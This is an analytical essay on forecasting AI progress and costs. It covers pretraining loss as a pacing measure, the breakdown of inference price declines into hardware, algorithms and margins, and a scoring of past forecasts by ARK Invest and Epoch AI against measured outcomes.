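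In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, or average prediction error per token. Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

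*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The date alone isn't enough to tell whether more compute or better methods caused the change. Converting the fall into effective compute also requires knowing the floor, the level that the loss approaches as compute grows. If the loss starts at 0.90 and the error above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.178, as in the corrected formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a year at the new rate equals a 5-fold rise in effective compute with a floor of 0.3 and about a 60-fold rise with a floor of 0.6.

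Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He argues against using it alone to set limits, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of his published figures, with scores from Anthropic's own capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
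|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable, so a measure of progress that relies on loss would miss the improvement. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

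Kaplan also notes that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress does not show up in a loss curve. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over directly to the leading companies' closed models. If it did, a forecaster who tracked only loss would miss about half of the yearly improvement in capability.

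## Forecasting inference prices from their causes

Forecasting AI prices from a single curve, whether drawn against time or cumulative tokens, means assuming that whatever made prices fall will continue to do so. In a component forecast, the forecaster instead splits the past fall into its causes, projects each one according to how long it can last, and multiplies the projections together. For inference, the usual causes are cheaper hardware, better algorithms and shrinking profit margins. Companies can keep improving hardware and algorithms for years, but they can't lower prices by shrinking margins once margins reach zero.

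### Splitting the fall into three parts

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, took the lowest token price that any provider charged for each model from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, which gives the price of running the whole test. They did this for GPQA Diamond, for a set of contest mathematics problems and for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. They then fitted

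log(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t + error

where t is the date and β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The table gives the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90% intervals for the main estimates.

| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
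| Best value, all developers | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32) |
| Best value, open-weight only | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | too few models |
| Every model | 3.8 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Every open-weight model | 1.2 | 2.7 | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first row as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The software estimate is based on 13 prices, and its interval is wide enough to include no fall.

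The second row is their control for profit margins. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competing hosts cannot charge much more than it costs to serve, and price trends should follow cost trends. Dividing the price trend by the improvement in hardware leaves about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithms, meaning every technical gain outside the hardware, including better training data and smaller models that learn from larger ones.

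Their hardware figure contains a small error. Epoch AI, whose analysis they cite, found that performance per dollar improves about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. They treated this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic part from 3.2-fold to about 3.5-fold, a small change compared with the GPQA Diamond interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

With the rounded figures, hardware and algorithms together account for a 1.3 × 3 = 3.9-fold price decline each year. If the total decline is 5- to 10-fold a year, the remaining factor of 1.3 to 2.6 comes from competition, shrinking margins and anything the method misses, such as subsidies or economies of scale.

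We can estimate this remainder more directly by dividing the first row of the table by the second, which cancels out the hardware figure. This gives 1.2 for GPQA Diamond and 2.5 for mathematics. But if the errors in the two rows are independent, the 90% ranges are roughly 0.4 to 3.4 and 0.8 to 8.2. Both include 1, the value at which competition has no effect. The clearest sign of competition is a single sudden price drop that Gundlach and colleagues saw among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond. Open-weight models did not share this drop.

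### Where open models mislead

A constant markup or subsidy does not change the rate at which prices fall, so it does not affect the control. But if the markup shrinks from 50% to zero over two years, the factor by which prices fall each year is 1.22 times the factor for costs, and the method attributes the extra decline to algorithms.

The same team, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, had published an earlier draft as *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, and a reader suggested two reasons prices might differ from costs. A host may set one price that covers fast responses, even though slow batches would cost it much less. Small hosts may also keep prices high to signal quality or to draw customers towards more profitable services. The team replied that picking the cheapest host for each model should reduce the first problem, and that they knew of no data on the second.

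Open-weight models also trail the leading models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026. Developers of open-weight models can learn from models that already exist, so their costs may fall at a different rate from those of the leading companies.

The draft removed the effect of hardware another way. It used the prices that hosts charged in 2025 for both old and new models, assuming that every host now runs them on current chips. Prices fell about 12-fold a year for the cheapest open models in each band of scores, and 3- to 4-fold a year in a regression across many models. In the later study, the figure for all open-weight models together on GPQA Diamond is 1.2-fold, less than hardware alone should supply. So the 3-fold estimate depends a good deal on which models the researcher counts.

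A single rate of decline also cannot apply to every level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Roodman similarly found that price declines slow with age. For the lowest scores, hardware accounts for a 1.3-fold annual decline, which leaves only another 1.3-fold for algorithms and margins combined.

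### How long each part can last

If a company's gross margin is m, its price is 1/(1 − m) times its cost, so cutting its margin can lower the price by at most that factor before it sells at a loss. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at about 44%. Giving up all of it would lower prices 1.8-fold, once. If margin cuts alone lowered prices 2.6-fold a year, the margin would be gone in seven months. At 1.3-fold a year, it would last a little over two years.

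Estimates of the margin vary widely depending on which costs an analyst counts. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* takes a much higher figure from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. A margin of 85% would let prices fall 6.7-fold before they reached cost, enough for two to seven years of decline at the same rates. Under either estimate, the margin is a poor basis for a forecast to 2035.

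Algorithmic progress has several causes, and some of them have limits. *Welcome to LLMflation*, by the investor Appenzeller (2024), lists quantisation, better serving software, smaller models and better training after the pretraining stage, alongside better chips and competition from open models. Appenzeller warned that some of these, particularly quantisation, might not continue. Moving from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts costs at least 4-fold. If providers did this over three years, the saving would be 1.6-fold a year, about two fifths of a 3-fold annual rate in logarithms, and would then stop. Going from 4 bits to 1, the limit, would cut costs by about another 4-fold.

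Shrinking the model offers more room for savings. Appenzeller noted that a model with one billion parameters had overtaken the 175-billion-parameter model of three years before, which means the size needed fell 5.6-fold a year. Developers also build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. By November 2025, many of the best-value models at higher scores on GPQA Diamond were of this type, while ordinary open models seemed to stall at an error rate of about 40%.

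In the draft by Gundlach and colleagues, the price of input tokens also fell almost twice as fast as that of output tokens. A model processes a prompt in one parallel pass but generates output one token at a time, and it must fetch its parameters from memory again for each token. A later PitchBook report concludes that the scarce supply of fast memory limits the cost of output. Forecasts should therefore assume that prices will fall more slowly for long reasoning than for document search.

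Hardware is the steadiest of the three over a decade but quite uneven from year to year. Epoch AI based its older 1.3-fold estimate on the inflation-adjusted release prices of leading chips, including the servers around them. Its newer estimate averages all the chips sold in each quarter, weighted by spending, and gives a gain of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

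Most of the price data in *The Price of Progress* come from that second period. If hardware accounts for a factor of 2 in the 4.6-fold price fall for open-weight models, algorithms account for only the remaining factor of 2.3. This probably overstates hardware's contribution, because hosts were still running many older chips.

The split between hardware and algorithms also depends on how analysts measure a chip. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so the saving from a switch from 16 bits to 4 counts as an algorithmic improvement, not a hardware one. Peak speed also leaves out memory and networking. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent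 work. If chip design accounts for much of that gain, peak speed understates hardware's share.

One way to separate the effects of hardware and software on inference prices is by their timing. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) point out in *InferenceMAX™*, a benchmark of inference systems, that hardware improves in yearly jumps as new chips ship, while serving software improves continuously. Running the same model on the same chip every month would isolate the effect of software.

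### Dearer chips and cheaper tokens

In 2026 chip rental prices rose while token prices fell. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The hourly cloud rent for the same chip rose 22% in the month to early September, to $3.28, because companies could not get enough newer chips, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

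Rents rose most for new chips. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median on-demand rent for the newest group rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Each median covers the chips that providers listed that month, so part of the rise may reflect the addition of more expensive chips.

Cheaper hardware therefore did not cause the fall in token prices in 2026, at least for companies that rent at current rates. Chips did more per dollar of purchase price, but owners raised rents instead of passing on the gain. If rents rise 1.4-fold while token prices halve, a provider must get 2.8 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep its margin, through better algorithms or a larger share of cached tokens.

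Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, takes the divergence as a sign that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge by a growing margin. The two price indexes cannot establish that, because one is per chip-hour and the other per token, and the number of tokens per chip-hour was changing. Company accounts are better evidence. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Revenue still comfortably covered this spending, which includes more than the cost of serving customers, but the ratio fell. Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

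Both other causes show up in the price cuts. Woolf notes that when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said the model needed less compute to serve than Opus 5, and he estimates that it costs users 40% to 60% less. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of the model it replaced. OpenAI's 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in July looks more like a response to rivals, since without it DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have been better value on OpenAI's own chart. This evidence doesn't give a forecaster a percentage for each cause, but it does show that a forecast with a fixed 1.3-fold yearly gain from hardware would have had the direction of hardware's effect wrong in 2026.

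### Why the best model costs more to run

While the price of any given score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Suppose the best model of one year answers a question with 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, or 2 cents. A year later, a cheap model gives an equally good answer for 0.2 cents, a tenth of the price. The new best model is also priced at $10 per million tokens but generates 20,000 tokens before it answers, so its better answer costs 20 cents, ten times as much as the previous best model's.

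Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, an account of a talk by a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, lists three things that raise inference bills: larger models, more reasoning tokens, and agents that take 20 to 100 turns per task. Gundlach and colleagues cite an extreme case, in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on a set of abstract puzzles.

Part of the measured progress in AI therefore comes from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, scores among the best-value models rose 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but only 0.68 a year when Gundlach and colleagues held the price of the test constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Holding the price constant reduced the rate of progress less on mathematics and software, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each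 answer more expensive. The evidence for GPQA Diamond is weaker than it looks, though, because holding the price constant made no difference among the seven models that set records there.

A high price at the frontier may not last long. In Woolf's timeline, the price of OpenAI's top model rose from $5 per million input tokens in June 2026 to $10 with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 29 September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2, and Woolf found it comparable to Astra. Epoch AI expects, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, that smaller, cheaper models will keep catching up with the frontier quickly even if chips stay scarce. Buyers should therefore plan for falling bills if they only need today's ability, but for a possible rise if they always want the best model available.

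### Component forecasts and experience curves

The table projects the price of a fixed ability over three years, using a factor of 7 a year for the single curve and a one-off factor of 1.8 for margins.

| Assumption | Fall in price over three years |
|---|---|
| One trend, 7-fold a year | 343-fold |
| Hardware 1.3-fold and algorithms 3-fold a year, margins 1.8-fold once | 106-fold |
| The same, but rising rents cancel the hardware gains | 48-fold |
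| Hardware 1.3-fold, algorithms slowing to 2-fold, margins 1.8-fold once | 31-fold |

The component forecasts are lower mainly because margins stop contributing. Splitting the price trend into parts doesn't change the forecast if every part keeps its old rate. Gundlach and colleagues get the algorithmic part by dividing one trend by another, so the parts multiply back to the original total. If the hardware figure is too high, the algorithmic figure is too low by the same factor. The split adds information only when there is a reason to project one part differently, such as a limit on margins.

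An experience curve needs a price series, a count of cumulative output and a forecast of future output, and for tokens the available figures for the last two are poor. A component forecast avoids the token count but needs separate price series for open and closed models, a hardware trend and a rough estimate of margins, which companies seldom publish.

When a forecast multiplies separate trends for algorithms and hardware, their errors also multiply, but the widest one accounts for most of the uncertainty. For algorithms on GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval over three years runs from 3.6-fold to about 310-fold, before allowing for future shocks. Adding the uncertainty in Epoch AI's newer hardware trend barely widens this interval if the two errors are independent. A single price trend fitted to the same benchmark gives 15-fold to about 1,500-fold, which is about as wide in relative terms, so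 splitting the forecast into its causes has little effect on precision.

Forecasting each cause separately makes the assumptions easier to check. A critic can accept the hardware figure and dispute the algorithmic one, whereas an experience curve combines exhausted and continuing causes in a single learning rate. But component forecasts also leave more room for judgement, and forecasters' judgement about costs has often been optimistic, as Schaeffer found with engineering studies of solar power. Experience curves have also been tested with hindcasts across dozens of technologies, and nobody has yet run a comparable set for component forecasts of AI prices.

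## How forecasts of AI compare with what happened

Few forecasts of AI's cost or capability have reached their target dates, and the outcomes are often hard to measure. So far, neither experience curves nor compute-based forecasts have clearly predicted cost better than the other. The record is clearer for capability, where most forecasts that extrapolated trends over time were too low.

### The scoring rule

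A forecast can be scored if it names a quantity and a date that has passed, and if that quantity was later measured in the same unit. The error is the natural logarithm of the outcome minus that of the forecast, so forecasting half the actual cost and forecasting double give errors of the same size. Most of the forecasts below run to 2030, so they are scored provisionally by comparing the yearly rate of change the forecaster expected with the rate since the forecast was made.

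Each forecast also depends on an input, such as how many chips manufacturers will make or how much developers will spend on a training run. Repeating the calculation with the input's actual value shows how much of the forecast's error came from the input. The remaining error comes from the curve or from a mismatch between units.

### ARK's forecasts of training cost

ARK Invest, an American investment firm, has forecast AI costs since at least 2020. It usually cites Wright's law, but its forecasts rely on the law to very different degrees.

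The first forecast, in ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020), uses only the date to predict cost. ARK estimated that training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on a public cloud cost about $1,000 in 2017 and about $10 in 2019, and expected it to cost $1 by the end of 2020. Checking that forecast requires an end-of-2020 price for training the same network to the same accuracy, but ARK's later forecasts moved to other targets.

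The 10-fold yearly fall behind the $1 forecast did not last for language models. In a 2023 episode of its podcast *FYI*, ARK Invest put the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. That is a 10-fold fall in two years, compared with the 100-fold fall expected at the 2020 rate. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) traces the $4.6 million figure to an outside estimate by the cloud company Lambda, not to OpenAI. ARK expected the cost to keep falling by about 70% a year through 2030, a forecast that is again a time trend.

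Downing (2022), in *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators*, made an experience-curve forecast for ARK. The unit was the training performance of one K80, an Nvidia chip from 2014, and the cost included three years of power and other running expenses.

| Chip | Year | Cost per unit of performance | Yearly fall since the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | $11,408 | |
| P100 | 2016 | $5,280 | 32% |
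| V100 | 2018 | $1,601 | 45% |
| A100 | 2020 | $620 | 38% |
| H100 | 2022 | $59 | 69% |

Downing estimated how many of these units manufacturers had made and found that cost fell 37.5% with each doubling of the total, equivalent to 48% a year. The forecast cost for 2030 was 5 cents.

A time trend fitted to the same data gives a fall from $59 to 31 cents over eight more years, rather than to the forecast 5 cents. Reaching 5 cents requires a fall of 59% a year. On Downing's curve, the forecast therefore depended on cumulative output growing about 3.7-fold a year, up from about 2.6-fold a year between 2014 and 2022.

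Output of AI chips grew nearly as fast as Downing's forecast required. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Cost did not fall as fast as the forecast required, at least by Epoch AI's measure, in which performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.

| | Yearly fall in cost | In log points |
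|---|---|---|
| Downing's forecast | 59% | 88 |
| Downing's curve with actual output growth | 55% | 81 |
| Measured | 33% | 40 |

Of the 48 log points of yearly error, 7 come from the output forecast and 41 from the curve. The measured figures imply a learning rate of about 21%, not 37.5%. One likely cause is the H100, the last chip in the data. Downing credited it with 15 times the performance of the A100, although its peak speed was only 6.4 times higher. Part of that 6.4-fold gain came from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A trend through the first four chips would have put the 2030 cost at about $5.

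This result could reverse if both sides used the same units. Downing measured how fast chips train large models, while Epoch AI measures peak speed, and the two can grow at different rates. For example, the amount of AI-agent work that the world's chips could do per unit of raw speed rose about 1.8-fold in a year. If training speed per dollar had outpaced peak speed per dollar by the same ratio, cost would have fallen 62% a year, slightly faster than Downing forecast. Cost has therefore fallen much more slowly than forecast when measured by peak speed, but it is unclear whether the same is true for training speed.

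### Fifty-three and forty-seven percent

ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* forecast that the cost of AI training would fall 75% a year through 2030, with better hardware cutting it 53% a year and better algorithms 47%. Together these cuts come to about 75%, because hardware leaves 47% of the cost after a year and algorithms leave 53% of that, or about a quarter of the original (0.47 × 0.53 = 0.249).

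ARK plotted the hardware and algorithm trends against cumulative chip output, measured in units like Downing's. For hardware, this is an experience curve. At Downing's learning rate, hardware costs would fall 53% a year if output grew 3.0-fold a year, slightly less than its actual growth. The axis makes little sense for algorithms, because making more chips doesn't itself improve training methods. The points would still fall on a line if algorithms improved steadily with time or research, because chip output also grew steadily. The algorithm forecast is therefore a time trend in practice. On a log scale, the experience curve accounts for 54% of the forecast decline and the time trend for 46%.

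The next table scores the two parts separately. Measured yearly gains from algorithms range from 1.9-fold, based on the cost of matching GPT-2 and excluding hardware gains, to 6-fold, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025.

| Part | ARK's forecast, per year | Measured, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.9-fold | 1.9- to 6-fold |
| Both | 4-fold (75%) | 2.8- to 8.9-fold (65% to 89%) |

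ARK's forecast that the cost would fall 75% a year is inside the measured range, but ARK was too optimistic about hardware and probably too pessimistic about algorithms. If algorithms improved 2.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, the two errors cancel and the total comes to 75%. The range is too wide to confirm ARK's figure or reject it. Anyone checking the forecast in 2030 will have to choose between two targets, because ARK also wrote that the cost would fall more than 40,000-fold between 2023 and 2030. That would take a fall of about 78% a year, whereas 75% a year gives about 16,000-fold over the seven years.

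According to ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030*, ARK's analysts were still estimating that training costs fall 75% a year and inference costs about 95%. The inference figure is close to Roodman's 13-fold (92%) yearly fall in the price of reaching a fixed score.

### The one target both methods forecast

ARK and Epoch AI both forecast how much performance a dollar would buy. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) used a time trend. It combined a 1.4-fold yearly gain in the speed of leading chips with slowly rising chip prices to forecast that performance per dollar would grow 1.3-fold a year.

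ARK's 2024 forecast implied that the performance per dollar of AI chips would rise by 76 log points a year, while Epoch AI's time trend implied 26. The measured average since 2023 is 40, which is closer to Epoch AI's forecast. Performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so measuring from mid-2024 gives a faster rate than measuring from 2023. Because chips arrive in generations, a fair test has to cover at least one full cycle from the date of each forecast. Epoch AI also made the measurements, so independent ones would help.

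### Training compute and training cost

For its 2025 projection, Epoch AI assumed that the compute of the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. In November 2026, it put the growth since 2020 at 5-fold a year. The two rates are close, but the comparison is only a partial test of the forecast because most of those years had already passed when Epoch AI made it.

Forecasts of training cost have varied more. Epoch AI's 2023 paper *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* projected future spending from past growth rates, and the rate depended heavily on the systems included. In 2024 Epoch AI made a new estimate for frontier models.

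| Epoch AI's estimate | Period | Growth in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, all systems | 2009–2022 | 3.1-fold (2.3–3.6) |
| 2023, six large-scale systems | 2016–2022 | 1.6-fold (1.3–2.5) |
| 2024, frontier models | From 2016 | 2.4-fold (2.0–3.1) |
| November 2026, frontier models | Current trend | 3.5-fold |

The rate for large-scale systems was far too low for forecasting the cost of frontier training runs, though it seemed the natural choice. Over four years it gives a 6-fold rise, while the current figure of 3.5-fold a year gives 150-fold. The rate for all systems was much closer, and its interval includes the current figure. Both rates came from the same kind of fit, so the error in the large-scale rate probably came from its sample of only six systems. The comparison is rough because the 2024 estimate covers the hardware and energy used up in the final training run, and the other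 estimates may count costs differently.

The 2025 projection also assumes that spending grows more slowly than the trend it describes. Epoch AI started from a cluster of about $3 billion at the start of 2025 and described the trend as about 3-fold a year, which would reach about $730 billion by 2030. Its median scenario uses $200 billion, or 2.3-fold growth a year, partly because Epoch AI lowered the figure after finding that the power demand looked too high.

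A rough check favours the lower path. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated that an H100 cost $24,000 to $48,000 in mid-2023, including its share of servers and networking. After adjusting for a 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar since then, that capacity would now cost about $10 billion to $19 billion. For November 2026, the 2.3-fold path gives $14 billion, which is within this range, and the 3-fold path gives $23 billion, which is above it. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre may serve several training runs, and developers can spread one run over several data centres.

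### Counting models above 10²⁶ FLOP

In that projection, Epoch AI mainly estimated, under three scenarios, how many notable AI models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators use such thresholds to decide which models to watch. Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run from spending, hardware and training time. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010. For each year, it sampled as many models from this distribution as the number of notable models it expected.

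| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models by 2027 | Models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI also ran a hindcast. With data up to 2022, the method's estimates of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. The hindcast extrapolated compute directly, so it did not test the forecasts of spending and hardware.

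The median forecast of about 30 models is for the start of 2027, but it may not be possible to check because the main companies keep their training compute secret. Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than outsiders had typically assumed. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP, since Kaplan said only "most".

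Counts based on outside estimates could therefore include Claude models that never crossed the threshold, so the forecast could match the database and still be too high. It is unclear how far this applies to other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on a statement by another of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish. Epoch AI also counts all models built on one pretraining run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once. A developer that uses its new compute for reinforcement learning on an old model may therefore add nothing to the count.

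The disclosure matters more for forecasts of capability. The first model that Epoch AI listed above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. If the compute used in the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year from then, it would have been near 10²⁷ FLOP by August 2026. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a tenth of that. Epoch AI may have been right about the largest run, but a forecaster who used that run to predict when the next advance would come would have assumed far more compute than Anthropic needed. McCandlish drew a similar conclusion for policy. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

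### Capability forecasts from the date

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models that preceded GPT-6 Astra.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and at the trend rate that would rise to about 168 a year later. Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above this, or five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 152 to 158, so the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 9 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, about 4 points above the same trend line.

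Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, urged caution about an earlier jump, from Claude Mythos. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may simply have caught up. It may also have scaled up training by an unusual amount, which brings later gains forward and cannot happen every year. Two models above the line are somewhat stronger evidence than one, and the trend also broke upwards in 2024, so forecasters should take the possibility of another break seriously.

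The earlier break produced a much larger error. Extending the rate of 6 points a year from September 2024 would have predicted a rise of 13 points by November 2026, while the rate of 14 points a year gives 30. The 17-point gap is more than a year of progress at the current rate. The forecast of time horizons without written reasoning was also too low, since in 2026 GPT-6 Astra passed the level forecast for 2028.

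Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss a "remarkable acceleration". Cotra and Denain found a slope for the period up to February 2026, and extending it another nine months would have predicted a loss about 0.1 too high. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that error comes from compute and how much from methods.

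A faster rise in training compute probably does not explain the break in the index, because Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown a steady 5-fold a year since 2020. Developers changed how they trained models and how long they let them reason, and a curve fitted to the old methods did not account for those changes.

### Capability forecasts from compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses compute to forecast METR's time horizon through 2030. In its model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute improves the algorithms. If both effects are steady, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. In a simplified version, compute grows at rate g, algorithms improve at rate s·g, and the horizon grows k times as fast as the two together. The horizon then grows at k(1 + s)·g, so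 halving g halves its growth rate.

Their target is four years away, but the proportionality between compute growth and horizon growth already looks doubtful. METR's horizon grew about 3.6-fold a year measured from 2019, but by late 2026 it was growing about 10-fold a year, which is 1.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. To stay proportional, compute growth would have had to rise from 5-fold to about 18-fold a year. It did not, and growth in broader spending did not rise that much either. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

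The likely reason is an explicit assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model that software progress cannot speed up without more compute. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI helping with the research, which is a step towards the process the model leaves out. The model may still be right about a slowdown in compute, though nobody has seen one yet.

Forecasts of time horizons are also becoming hard to score, because METR's older tasks could not measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. A forecast of 8 hours for that model was clearly too low, but the finding can't show whether a forecast of 40 hours was right. Discarding the forecasts that can't be scored would bias the record, because the only errors left would be forecasts that were too low.

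## What each method predicts when growth slows or speeds up

Sahal showed that an experience curve and a time trend give the same forecast while output grows steadily. When output growth slows or speeds up, only the experience curve's forecast changes. Forecasts of capability from training compute also differ when compute growth slows, depending on whether they assume that methods keep improving. Forecasters in late 2026 have to consider both a slowdown and a speedup, because the supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than in 2023 and AI has begun to speed up AI research.

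### When use slows

Suppose the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year while the total number of tokens ever served grows 10-fold a year. The experience-curve exponent is then 1.11. If growth in the total slows to 3-fold a year, the time trend still forecasts a 13-fold annual fall in price, but the experience curve forecasts a fall of only 3^1.11, or 3.4-fold. Over three years, the time trend forecasts a fall of about 2,200-fold and the experience curve about 39-fold.

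If growth in total use drops from 10-fold to 3-fold a year, daily use has stopped growing, at least in the first year. After a year of 10-fold growth, daily use is so high that holding it flat for another twelve months would still multiply the total 3.3-fold. If daily use stayed flat, the experience curve would forecast price falls of 3.8-fold, 1.8-fold and 1.5-fold in successive years.

A component forecast also needs an assumption about research. Suppose that hardware accounts for a 1.3-fold fall each year and algorithms for a further 10-fold, although in practice part of the fall comes from shrinking margins.

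| Scenario | Time trend | Experience curve | Component forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows 10-fold, research continues | 13-fold | 13-fold | 13-fold |
| Use grows 3-fold, research continues | 13-fold | 3.4-fold | 13-fold |
| Use grows 3-fold, algorithms slow in proportion | 13-fold | 3.4-fold | 3.9-fold |

If hardware gains slowed in the same proportion, the component forecast would also be 3.4-fold. Using an experience curve for tokens therefore means assuming that every cause of falling prices slows in the same proportion as growth in use.

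Whether that is reasonable depends on why use slowed. If customers lost interest, investors would probably cut research budgets as well, and the experience curve's forecast would be roughly right. If companies ran short of chips, they would have more reason to reduce the compute needed to serve each token, and prices might keep falling fast. The shortage could still keep posted prices up for a while.

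Research also affects prices with a delay. If growth in research staff fell from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the growth rate of cumulative research would fall only about halfway to its new level in the first year. A forecaster who cut the algorithmic rate all at once would underestimate how much prices fall the next year.

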